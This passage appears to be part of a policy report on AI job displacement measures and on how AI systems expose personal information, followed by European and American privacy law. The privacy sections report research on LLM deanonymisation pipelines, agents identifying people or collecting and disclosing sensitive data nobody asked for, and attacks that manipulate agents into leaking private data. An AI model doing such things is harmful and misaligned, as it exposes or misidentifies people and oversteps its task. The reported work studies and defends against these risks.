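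Scale is another problem. Raimondo now runs the non-profit RAISE US with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. It started in June 2026 with $500 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to The Stack's *AI layoffs are soaring, this non-profit raised $500m to retrain workers* (2026). Allwork.Space reports that it will begin in Arkansas, Maryland, Utah and Connecticut, and that it may test whether people can keep unemployment benefits while they start a business. If retraining one person costs $10,000, $500 million would retrain 50,000 people. A House bill that congress.wiki (2026) summarises would authorise $40 million a year for displaced workers, enough to retrain 4,000 people a year at that cost.

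Choosing what to train people for is also hard. A 24-year-old might become a nurse or an electrician, and Brookings recommends a large effort to fill such jobs because employers have been short of workers for years. But a 56-year-old claims clerk might reasonably decide that a four-year apprenticeship isn't worth starting, and would probably benefit more from wage insurance.

### Senator Warner's transition fund

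In July 2026, Warner introduced a bill for a National Workforce Transition Fund, which would pay for most of these measures for five years. It would cover training accounts, grants for industry partnerships, and help with housing, child care and transport during training. Wage insurance is only one of several possible pilot projects. A board with equal numbers of business, labour, and government or education representatives would advise the labour secretary.

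The bill avoids a problem with the trade programme by not requiring workers to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of their difficulty. The labour secretary would use indicators such as benefit claims, wage losses and entry-level hiring to decide who gets priority. But the priority groups include people on unemployment benefits, people whose pay has fallen, recent graduates, workers in exposed occupations and anyone trying to move into an occupation that needs staff. Nearly every jobseeker belongs to at least one of these groups, so the bill leaves the department to decide whom to help first.

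The bill would finance the fund by ending bonus depreciation for AI data centres. This tax rule currently lets American companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. The Treasury would transfer the extra revenue to the fund. A facility would count as an AI data centre if it had at least one graphics chip and used at least a fifth of its capacity for AI.

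Companies would still deduct the full cost, but over several years. If they bought $100 billion of servers every year, paid tax at 21% and used the normal five-year schedule, the change would raise $16.8 billion in the first year, then $10.1 billion, $6.0 billion, $3.6 billion and $1.2 billion as deductions for older servers accumulated. After that, the companies would get the money back through lower taxes. In effect, the fund would spend a loan from data centre owners that later taxpayers would repay.

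The amounts would be larger if spending on data centres kept growing. Revenue would still be highest at the start, while job losses may come later. Congress would also have to approve the fund's spending, so the fund could not pay out automatically in a crisis. The bill will expire with this Congress in January 2027 unless it passes.

### Slowing job losses

A government can also try to keep people with their current employers for longer. Anthropic suggests tax credits over several years for companies that adopt AI and move staff into substantially different roles instead of laying them off. It cites evidence that such incentives preserve jobs during shocks but can also prop up unproductive firms. Fraud was widespread in a similar American scheme during the pandemic.

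The biggest cost of paying companies to keep workers is usually the money spent on jobs that were safe anyway. If a company gets $5,000 for each worker it keeps, and would have kept nine out of ten of them without the money, the government pays $50,000 for each job it saves. Warner's bill is meant to limit this by requiring employers to set targets, consult workers and repay the grant if they break the agreement. But employers would still know much better than officials which jobs were at risk.

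State laws mostly restrict the use of AI in particular decisions or occupations. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone protects workers from being fired without human review. It will do little for employment, because a manager can still approve 400 firings recommended by AI. Illinois went further in 2025 and banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, according to Brookings. Bills in New York would tax companies that replace workers, or deny them subsidies. Occupational bans like Illinois's save jobs in the short run but make services more expensive. They are easiest to defend where a mistake by an AI system could hurt a patient or a student.

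Unions would rather bargain over automation at work. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI after a long strike in 2023. But fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings found that the occupations most exposed to AI are the least unionised. *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, therefore combines limits on automated management with stronger social insurance. It argues that workers who can afford to leave a bad job have more power over how their employer uses AI.

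The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that OpenAI also proposes a formal say for workers and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. If AI cuts the work of a ten-person team by a fifth, the company can keep all ten people at 32 hours a week on full pay, or keep eight at 40 hours. The first option saves nothing on wages, so most companies would probably choose the second unless a union or a law stopped them.

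Anthropic's most surprising proposal is that it would support government rules on how quickly AI displaces workers if unemployment reached around 10%. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Anthropic doesn't specify what the rules would be. They could limit how many staff an employer replaces in a year, but that would be labour law, and companies could avoid it by not hiring. Another option is to delay the release of new models, which would be frontier regulation but wouldn't stop employers from using the models they already had.

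### Anthropic's three tiers

These measures come together in the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, which matches policies to the severity of disruption.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people having to change jobs | Capital accounts, wage insurance, retention credits, easier licensing of occupations, training grants and job matching |
| About 10% | Automatic extension of unemployment insurance, help for the hardest-hit industries, payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job, and rules on the pace of displacement |
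| Above historical peaks | Longer and broader income support, more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching, and new taxes and forms of redistribution |

Unemployment insurance leaves out new graduates, and payments to people who can't find a first job would fill that gap. Anthropic also recognises that good policies for a temporary shock could be wrong for a permanent one. If work became permanently scarce, measures that tie income more closely to having a job could make matters worse, so Anthropic expects to phase out some of the tools in the framework's first two tiers. It would keep wage insurance, but with higher caps and for longer.

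The framework is least specific about its third tier, where the danger is greatest. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that tier, and lists candidates such as levies on AI use, higher capital gains taxes, sovereign wealth funds and universal basic income. It says it is willing to pay its fair share but doesn't say how much that would be. The uncertainty is real, since no country has had record output and record unemployment together for long. But Anthropic also benefits from not naming a rate, because it might owe the tax.

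### Unemployment as a trigger

Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger because people understand it and the government measures it every month. The rate counts only people who are looking for work, which is a serious weakness if people stop looking because AI makes the search seem pointless.

Suppose the American labour force is 170 million and 7.5 million are unemployed, a rate of 4.4%. AI then displaces another 10 million people. If they all look for work, the rate rises to 10.3% and the second tier begins. If half of them stop looking, the rate rises only to 7.6% and the second tier does not begin. Early retirement and a return to full-time study would have the same effect.

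The unemployment rate also doesn't reflect pay cuts. The worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $42,000 counts as employed. If 10 million people took the same cut, they would lose a total of $180 billion a year and the unemployment rate would not change.

Anthropic recognises these problems and also tells governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income. It doesn't set levels for these measures, so they can't trigger anything yet. One improvement would be to start support when either unemployment or the share of 25-to-54-year-olds without a job passed a set level. That would count most people who stop looking for work, though falling pay would need a separate measure.

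Unemployment can also reach a trigger for reasons unrelated to AI. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020, and AI caused neither rise. This hardly matters for unemployment benefits, because people need money however they lost their jobs. But rules that slowed the use of AI would have been useless in 2009, so a trigger for such rules would need evidence that AI was the cause. "Historical peaks" also needs a definition. Unemployment reached about 25% in the Great Depression, so the third tier could start at 15% or at 25%, a difference of about 17 million people.

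The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, two think tanks that often disagree, are using another of OpenAI's grants to develop better triggers. Their commission will connect measurable signs of disruption to sets of policies prepared in advance. It would be useful if both organisations could accept the same numbers.

### Capital accounts and higher taxes on capital

If wages collapse while output grows, as in Korinek and Suh's model, income support might eventually have to come from the owners of machines. One way to prepare is to make everybody an owner through investment accounts. The federal government already puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would make these accounts permanent and extend them to young adults, then to workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain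 or move, and shares in AI companies could provide some of the funding.

Accounts like these grow slowly. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 becomes $1,160 in three years and about $2,400 in 18. That would pay for a short course but not for a year without a job. Anthropic admits that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near future, so it wants to start them early. Their value depends almost entirely on the size of the deposits, which Anthropic does not specify.

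Higher taxes on capital would raise far more. Governments generally tax wages more heavily than investment income, so they lose revenue when income moves from workers to owners. Suppose wages make up 60% of a $30 trillion economy, and the tax rates are 30% on wages and 15% on capital. If five percentage points of income shifted from wages to capital, the government would lose $225 billion a year. Growth of about 3% would make up the loss, so a productive AI economy might be able to afford support even at today's rates, but not if wages fell much further.

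OpenAI's April 2026 paper proposes higher capital gains taxes "at the top", taxes on companies' lasting profits from AI and taxes related to automated labour, according to The Decoder. The paper doesn't give rates. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that companies shouldn't get better tax treatment for buying software than for employing people, according to Brookings. Narrowing this gap would be worthwhile even if AI eliminated few jobs, because the tax system would no longer encourage automation that saves little apart from tax.

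### What a levy on AI companies would raise

A levy aimed at AI companies is more popular than a general tax, but it would raise much less. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). These unaudited figures project recent sales over a full year and include customers outside the United States, and the two companies may count sales through cloud companies differently.

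A 5% levy on the combined $135 billion would raise $6.75 billion a year. About 7.5 million Americans were unemployed at the start of 2026, so splitting the money equally among them would give each $900, or roughly two weeks of average unemployment benefit.

At 10% unemployment, the same money would give 17 million people about $400 each. Paying each of them $20,000 a year would cost $340 billion. A 5% levy would raise that much only if the companies' revenue were $6.8 trillion, about 50 times what it is now. Revenue would presumably be much higher if AI had replaced that many workers, but probably not that high. Much of the gain would go to the companies that use AI, or to their customers through lower prices, and a levy on developers' revenue would not tax it.

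Such a levy would also miss companies that run downloaded open-weight models on their own computers, because they pay no developer and there is no sale to tax. A levy on tokens or computing power could cover those companies, but it would charge a hospital that uses AI to read more scans as much as a call centre that uses it to dismiss staff. OpenAI is funding the Tax Foundation to compare the options. The foundation generally favours low and simple taxes, so it will probably be sceptical of special levies, though that would not make its conclusions wrong.

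### Public wealth funds and basic income

OpenAI's best-known proposal is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), the paper that proposed the fund, describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the financing. By July OpenAI had reportedly become more specific, suggesting in talks with the White House that it donate between 1% and 5% of its shares, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

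Suppose OpenAI is worth $1 trillion. A 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each of 340 million Americans. A fund that held this stake and paid out 4% of its value each year could send each person about $6. If ten companies of that size each gave 5%, the yearly payment would be about $60.

The Next Web (2026) compares the idea with Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays an annual dividend. Alaska's fund holds more than $80 billion for fewer than 750,000 residents, and paid each of them $1,000 in 2025. A national fund would need about $8.5 trillion to pay every American the same amount at a 4% payout. The stake would have to grow well beyond that to pay people enough to live on.

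Another criticism, made by Futurism, is that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could expand tested programmes instead. Holding a diverse range of shares, as OpenAI proposes, would reduce that risk. But gifts of shares in AI companies would make the fund less diversified, at least until it sold them.

Universal basic income would pay everyone regardless of what happened to AI shares. Amodei favours considering it if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests funding it through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. At $1,000 a month for about 265 million adults, it would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly 500 times what the 5% levy would raise.

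*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) describes an American trial that paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than the comparison group. That is a small reduction, and it would matter even less if jobs were scarce. But the trial can't show how paying everyone would affect prices, taxes or politics. While most people still have jobs, better unemployment insurance does more per dollar, because the money goes to people who have lost their income.

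The AI companies' proposals are therefore least developed where they would cost the companies most. OpenAI's vision of public ownership is more ambitious, and Anthropic is clearer about when each policy should start, but neither gives a tax rate or a budget. Critics of new spending can fairly argue that nobody should create a permanent programme without those figures, particularly while unemployment is still low. They have a weaker case against modernising benefit offices or reviving wage insurance, which together would cost little compared with a basic income.

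### Which of these belong in a frontier safety law

Labour departments and tax authorities can run almost all of these measures without a frontier safety law. Amodei also keeps his economic proposals separate from the testing law he recommends, which covers only the same four risks as Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework.

The exception is a duty on developers to report how customers use their models. They could publish how often the models complete whole tasks without help, broken down by occupation. It would be convenient to put this duty in a frontier law, which already identifies the companies. But a labour statistics law that counted business customers might work better, because it would also cover cheaper models.

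A public wealth fund could also make frontier policy harder to enforce. If the fund owned 5% of a trillion-dollar developer, and an order to halt the developer's newest model cut its share price by a fifth, the fund would lose $10 billion. Officials would have to weigh that loss, and smaller dividends for voters, against harm that might never happen. If Congress accepts such shares, it should give them to an independent manager who can sell them, and keep that manager separate from whoever decides whether a model is safe.

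## How AI systems expose personal information

Researchers can test for privacy harm more directly than for job losses. They can plant an invented biography in a model's training data, or remove the name from a real person's posts, and then check whether a model produces the missing details. AI can expose personal information in five ways. A model can memorise it in training, infer it from ordinary text, or use it to link an anonymous account to a name. People can also give it to a chatbot or agent, and companies and governments can use AI to analyse data they already hold or can buy.

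### Personal data in the training text

Developers train language models on text copied largely from the web, including CVs, court records and forum posts. A model can learn a passage well enough to reproduce it word for word, even though it doesn't store the documents as files. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) uses a broader test than exact copying, under which a model holds personal data if someone can recover a link between a person, a property and a value, such as a named woman, the property "date of birth" and the date itself.

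Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured what makes a model memorise text. They trained some models on ordinary web text and others on the same text with extra passages, including invented biographies, repeated up to 256 times. They chose at random how often each passage appeared, so they could separate the effect of repetition from other factors. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the training set. A password that appears once is easier to recover from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion. Models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training.

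Larger models may memorise more, but the evidence is mixed. Earlier studies summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that memorisation rises with a model's capacity. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found only a marginal difference between models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, though the 1-billion-parameter model memorised less. Google saw no personal information in the memorised text.

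In most such tests, researchers try hard to extract training text, which ordinary users don't do. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared deliberate extraction with ordinary prompting in three models whose entire training data could be searched. When the models were given the first 50 tokens of a training document, between 0.14% and 0.52% of outputs were exact copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the figure was at most 0.03%. Without a prompt, the models often copied as much as they did with the 50-token prompts, but mostly licences, code and templates. A chatbot user is therefore unlikely to see a stranger's address by accident, although none of the three models was a finished chatbot.

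Only the developer can do much about this route. It can filter personal details out of the training data, but filters make mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that language models can miss ambiguous names, which might include surnames like Baker.

Differential privacy guarantees mathematically that no single training example has more than a limited effect on the model. The developer limits how much each example can change the model during training and adds random noise. The chance of any particular result with the example in the data is then at most e^ε times the chance without it, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, with an ε of at most 2, so the factor is at most about 7.4. Google tested the model on roughly a million training samples and detected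 no memorisation.

The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If someone's details appear in five sequences, the factor for all five together rises to e^10, about 22,000, which leaves that person almost no guaranteed protection. The privacy protection also made the model much less useful. It answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of similar size, and its general performance was close to models from about five years earlier.

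### Traits inferred from ordinary text

A person who never states their age or city can still reveal both by mentioning a tram line, a school or a television programme. Robin Staab and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 by showing that language models could infer location, occupation and income from online posts.

How well a model infers personal traits depends heavily on the data it receives. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on invented social media profiles. The average score for inferring a person's sex was 19 from text alone and 93 when the models also received images. No model scored above 6 for income. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) gave models only the adverts that websites had shown a person. The models inferred personal traits at least as well as human judges did, but neither inferred income well.

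Even a better model can't infer personal information from data that contains no clues to it, which limits how much inference can expose. But wrong inferences can also do harm. An insurer may raise a customer's price because a model inferred that the customer is ill, whether or not the inference is correct.

Writers can't easily prevent this, because few people know which of their remarks are revealing. A developer could train its model to refuse, but some requests look like normal marketing, such as describing a typical customer from a set of reviews. Writers can also alter their text before posting it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that cut the accuracy of inferences from real Reddit posts to below 5% on open-weight models. Only part of the method works against closed models, and the method can't protect posts that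 other people have already copied.

### Linking accounts to names

Re-identification goes further because it attaches a name to everything an account has posted. Older methods worked on structured data. In 2008, researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named people with an algorithm written for the task. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated that kind of test with AI agents and plain-language instructions. Given two slightly altered film ratings, GPT-5 picked the right person out of 1,000 in 79% of cases, compared with 56% to 60% for the old algorithm and 53% for Claude 4.5.

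Language models can also use messy text, which the old algorithm couldn't. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each account's posts into details such as jobs, places and interests.
2. The system turns each summary into a list of numbers and finds the candidates with the most similar lists.
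3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one or none.
4. The system gives each match a confidence score and reports only those above a chosen level.

Lermen and colleagues used the method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News, a technology forum. When set so that 99% of the matches it claimed were correct, it found 45% of the true matches. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. In a separate test, an agent with web access tried to identify 338 Hacker News users and named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

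These results probably overstate the danger to careful users. Everyone in both tests had publicly linked their two accounts before the researchers removed the links, so they weren't trying to hide. The risk also depends on how much a person posts. Among Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, the system matched 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

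Some people who expected anonymity have been exposed too. Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists after removing identifying details. Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports convincing matches for 6 of the 24 scientists who had mentioned a publication. Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists and believed they had succeeded with 9. The researchers judged these matches by hand because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the correct identities.

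*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 set-ups of various models on 822 artificial interviews generated from public information about real people. The best five set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Three open-weight models did so in 15% to 28% of cases without searching the web, so deleting a web page wouldn't always protect the person it describes.

An agent can identify someone even when nobody asks it to. In 20 of Ko and colleagues' test cases, the task was a harmless analysis of two data sets, and Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of them.

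### Correct and false matches

Suppose an attacker has a list of named people and 100,000 pseudonymous accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people on the list. The system correctly matches 60% of those 1,000 accounts and wrongly matches 0.1% of the other 99,000.

| Accounts | Number | Named by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is on the list | 1,000 | 600, all correctly |
| Owner is not on the list | 99,000 | 99, all wrongly |

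An error rate of 0.1% sounds tiny, but 99 of the 699 names are wrong, or about one in seven. If only 100 accounts had a true match, the same system would produce 60 correct names and about 100 false ones. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula for the share of correct names:

πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of accounts that have a true match. Of these accounts, T is the share that the system matches correctly, and M is the share that it matches to the wrong person, which the example assumes is zero. F is the share of all other accounts that the system matches to anybody. An attacker can make a larger share of the claimed matches correct by accepting only very confident ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, a version of their system could find about 9% of the true matches, with 90% of its claimed matches correct.

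All 699 names on the list look equally certain to a reader. The 600 people identified correctly lose their anonymity for good, and a violent former partner might learn where one of them now lives. The 99 people identified wrongly get the blame for words they never wrote, and they may find it very hard to clear their names, because the best proof would be for the real author to come forward.

At $1 to $4 per account, running the agent on the whole set would cost $100,000 to $400,000, or about $170 to $670 for each correct name. A company or government could afford that, and a stalker interested in one account would need only a few dollars.

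### How well defences against re-identification work

Publishers can alter a data set before releasing it, and forums can limit bulk downloads. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their 822 interviews, using 12 set-ups. They chose interviews that at least one set-up had already solved, so the success rate before any defence was higher than for the full set.

| Defence | Average share of people still identified |
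|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Mask names, places and organisations | 62% |
| Mask them and reword the text | 46% |
| Delete phrases that a specially trained model marks as revealing | 35% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34% |
| Instruct the attacking model to protect privacy | 22% |

The averages understate the risk because an attacker can try several models. After masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Adding false details worked better than masking, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details can also ruin the interviews for honest research.

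The privacy instruction has the best average, but its results ranged from 0% to 58% depending on the model, and a determined attacker wouldn't use it. When agents withheld a name, they had already found it during their search in 37% of cases, and 58% of their answers still described the person in detail. Ko and colleagues found that a similar instruction could prevent linking but made the agents worse at legitimate work.

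Refusals built into a model might be harder to get around than an instruction, but Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about them. Their system splits the attack into summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks harmless on its own. In addition, two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, which an attacker could run without a company monitoring their use.

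### Stored conversations and agents

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that people tell chatbots intimate things. If the company stores the conversations, a thief, a dishonest employee or a court order can expose them. This risk hardly depends on how capable the model is. The company can reduce it by storing less data and deleting it sooner.

Running the model on the user's own device keeps conversations off the company's computers. But a phone can't run the largest models, and the protection ends when the model searches the web or sends an email.

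Agents with access to mail and files also create a risk that they will read more personal information than a task requires. To book a medical appointment, an agent may need to read one email from a clinic, but it might open the whole folder. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 cases and found that they often collected sensitive information they didn't need. Agents that were better at completing tasks tended to collect more of it. Instructions to respect privacy prevented only a small part of this unnecessary collection.

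An agent can also reveal information that no single document contains. In one test from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), models used several tools to carry out a routine background review. GPT-5.4 completed the review without disclosing the person's criminal justice status. Qwen3-32B, a smaller and less capable open-weight model, worked out the status from a code in the records and reported it, although nobody needed to know.

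Attackers can cause leaks deliberately. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) demonstrates attacks that manipulate live agents into disclosing private information by misrepresenting the task. The test accounts, in Gmail and Notion, contained invented health details. The paper also presents a defence based on information-flow control, in which software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that break a rule. Such a rule might let a diagnosis go from an email to the user's calendar but not to an outside address. The defence blocked every attack demonstrated in the paper, though attackers may find new ones.

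*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of the field, also recommends information-flow control as the most useful single defence, because it can catch leaks that build up over many steps. The survey found that every existing test covers only one part of an agent's work, such as its memory or its tools. As a result, nobody has a good estimate of how often a complete agent leaks data in normal use. The company that builds the agent can do the most to prevent leaks, by controlling which data the agent can reach and where it can send them.

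### Bulk analysis of available data

Companies held enormous amounts of personal data long before chatbots existed. Clearview AI, for example, copied billions of photographs from websites and used them to build a facial recognition service without a frontier model. Curl and Rozenshtein report that American police had searched it nearly a million times by 2023.

Language models make it much cheaper to read records that don't fit in a table. If an investigator needs three hours to study one person, studying a million people would take about 1,500 working years. At $1 to $4 per person, an AI agent could do the same work for $1 million to $4 million. This could produce a profile of everyone in a city, including people nobody suspects of anything.

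Old data can become more revealing as well. In 2006, AOL published its users' search histories without their names, and it can't take the data back. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 of these histories, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. They removed histories in which users had searched for their own names. The agent found ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence.

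Preventing this exposure depends mainly on whoever collects, sells or buys the data. Amodei says that the legal gap that lets American authorities buy such data predates AI, but that AI makes the purchases far more revealing. A model developer could forbid its customers to do mass profiling, but it wouldn't see what a government did with a downloaded model.

### Which routes grow with capability

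Re-identification has the clearest link to better models. When Wen and Li increased GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort, its success rate at re-identification rose from 39% to 48%. Better models affect the risk from stored conversations mainly because people may confide more in a more helpful chatbot.

| Route | What better models add | What depends on data practices | Who can do most |
|---|---|---|---|
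| Memorisation | Perhaps more memorised text, though training methods can offset this | Repeated personal details in the training data | Model developer |
| Inference | Better use of weak clues and images | Public posts and advertising records | Platforms, and developers in part |
| Re-identification | Cheaper and more accurate matching | Public profiles and poorly anonymised data sets | Data publishers and platforms |
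| Conversations and agents | Agents that can reach and combine more data | How much companies store and what agents may open | Chatbot and agent companies |
| Bulk analysis | Cheap reading of unstructured records | Collection and sale of personal data | Data holders and governments |

A rule could require frontier developers to test their models for re-identification before release, as they already do for hacking, but open-weight models would limit the rule's effect here too. Restrictions on collecting and selling data would work regardless of which model someone used.

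## Privacy law, government surveillance and the monitoring of users

Most rules that protect people from these exposures are part of general data law. Europe has had a strong version since 2018 and is considering whether to loosen it for AI. The United States has state laws and industry-specific rules. Frontier safety policy creates its own privacy problem, because a developer looking for dangerous users has to examine everyone else's conversations too.

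### The GDPR and AI models

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs one of six legal bases to process it: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights don't outweigh. Processing sensitive data, such as health records, requires a further justification.

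A developer that copies text from the web can't ask millions of strangers for consent, so it usually relies on legitimate interest. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, published an opinion on how this works for AI models. The developer has to do three things:

1. Name an interest that is lawful, specific and real, such as building a chatbot or detecting fraud.
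2. Show that it needs the personal data and has no less intrusive way to reach the same goal.
3. Weigh its interest against the effect on the people in the data, including whether they could reasonably expect this use of what they wrote.

Safeguards can affect whether courts allow AI training on personal data. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its models on European adults' public posts, partly because Meta had given users a way to object.

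The opinion also considers whether a trained model contains personal data. It treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, given every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. A developer therefore can't claim a model is anonymous just because ordinary users rarely see copied text, since others may extract it deliberately.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to delete the data or, in serious cases, the model. Another company that wants to use the model is supposed to check how the developer made it. But if the developer made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use. This gives developers a reason to filter carefully, but it also lets them benefit from data they had no right to collect.

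### What the EU proposes to change

The European Commission proposed its "Digital Omnibus" in two parts in November 2025. The part on the AI Act has been in force since July 2026 and mainly postpones duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The part on the GDPR is not yet law. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

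The most disputed change is a new article on personal data in AI, numbered 88bis in the Council's text. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports, citing the privacy group noyb, that the law would presume an overriding legitimate interest for companies that train or use AI. Article 88bis would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and posts they wrote decades ago. In Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech*, noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, complains that something illegal in a spreadsheet would become legal if an AI agent did it. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, supports the Commission's proposal because it confirms that legitimate interest can justify AI development, subject to safeguards.

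How much the amendments would change depends on who has the burden of proof in the balancing test. Regulators already accept legitimate interest as a legal basis for training in some cases, so an article that only confirmed this would change little. A presumption in the company's favour would change more. The company now has to show that its interest outweighs the person's, but under a presumption the person might have to show the opposite. Schrems, who regularly sues technology companies, tends to read such texts pessimistically. White describes the same amendments more mildly in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, as clarifications that need safeguards.

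Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent* notes that the Council's text keeps people's existing right to object, but that right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a developer has their old posts. The extension from training AI to using it may matter most. Schrems argues that personalised advertising, which now often needs consent, could become lawful without consent if AI selects the adverts.

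Reports differ on whether the Council has also narrowed the definition of personal data. White and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* say it kept the current one, while The Paypers says user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the law. These accounts can be reconciled, because the Council rejected the Commission's new definition but added an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. The EU's data protection authorities had criticised the Commission's definition in an opinion summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

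Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that, under this article, the same records can be personal data for the company that holds the key to the codes but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The EU's highest court took a similar view in 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had argued in March that treating the same data differently for different companies would fragment the law.

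The exemption could be valuable to AI developers. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner*, in a commentary on the regulators' draft guidelines, points out that a recipient outside the GDPR needs no legal basis, has no duty to delete anything and could train a model on the records. But AI also narrows the exemption. An agent can now identify the owner of an account for a few dollars, which gives many more recipients a reasonable means of doing so. As a result, records that were anonymous in a buyer's hands in 2023 may now be personal data.

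The buyer is the first to judge whether the data can be re-identified, and has a strong incentive not to check carefully. Article 25a would be safer if it required recipients to try to re-identify a sample with a current model before claiming the exemption.

The Council would also require companies to report a data breach only if it is likely to put people at high risk, and would extend the deadline from 72 hours to 96. A theft of chatbot conversations would nearly always meet that threshold. A company might decide that a theft of coded usage records does not, and it could be wrong for the same reason.

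### The missing American law

Congress has repeatedly tried to pass a general privacy law, most recently with the SECURE Data Act, which Republican representatives Brett Guthrie and John Joyce introduced on 22 April 2026. Meanwhile, Americans depend mostly on state laws. The law firm Wiley's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) counted 21 comprehensive state laws in April, and the news agency IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026) gave 22 in June.

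These laws typically let residents see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them and opt out of its sale. Most exempt publicly available information, so they offer little protection against a developer that copies forum posts or a stranger who links those posts to a name. Some narrower laws are stricter. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent, and California lets residents use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their data.

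The SECURE Data Act would create similar rights nationally. According to National Law Review's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026), it would apply to companies that handle data on more than 200,000 consumers a year and have at least $25 million in revenue. It would also cover companies that handle data on 100,000 consumers and make a quarter of their revenue from selling it. Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act* adds that people could not sue, and that regulators would have to give a company 45 days to correct a violation before acting.

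The bill's weak point for chatbots is its limit on collection, which would allow a company to collect only what it reasonably needs for the purposes it discloses. Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, objects that companies already have to keep the promises in their privacy policies. A chatbot company could disclose that it keeps conversations to improve its models, and almost any conversation would then count as necessary. The European test, which is whether the company could manage with less data, is harder to get around.

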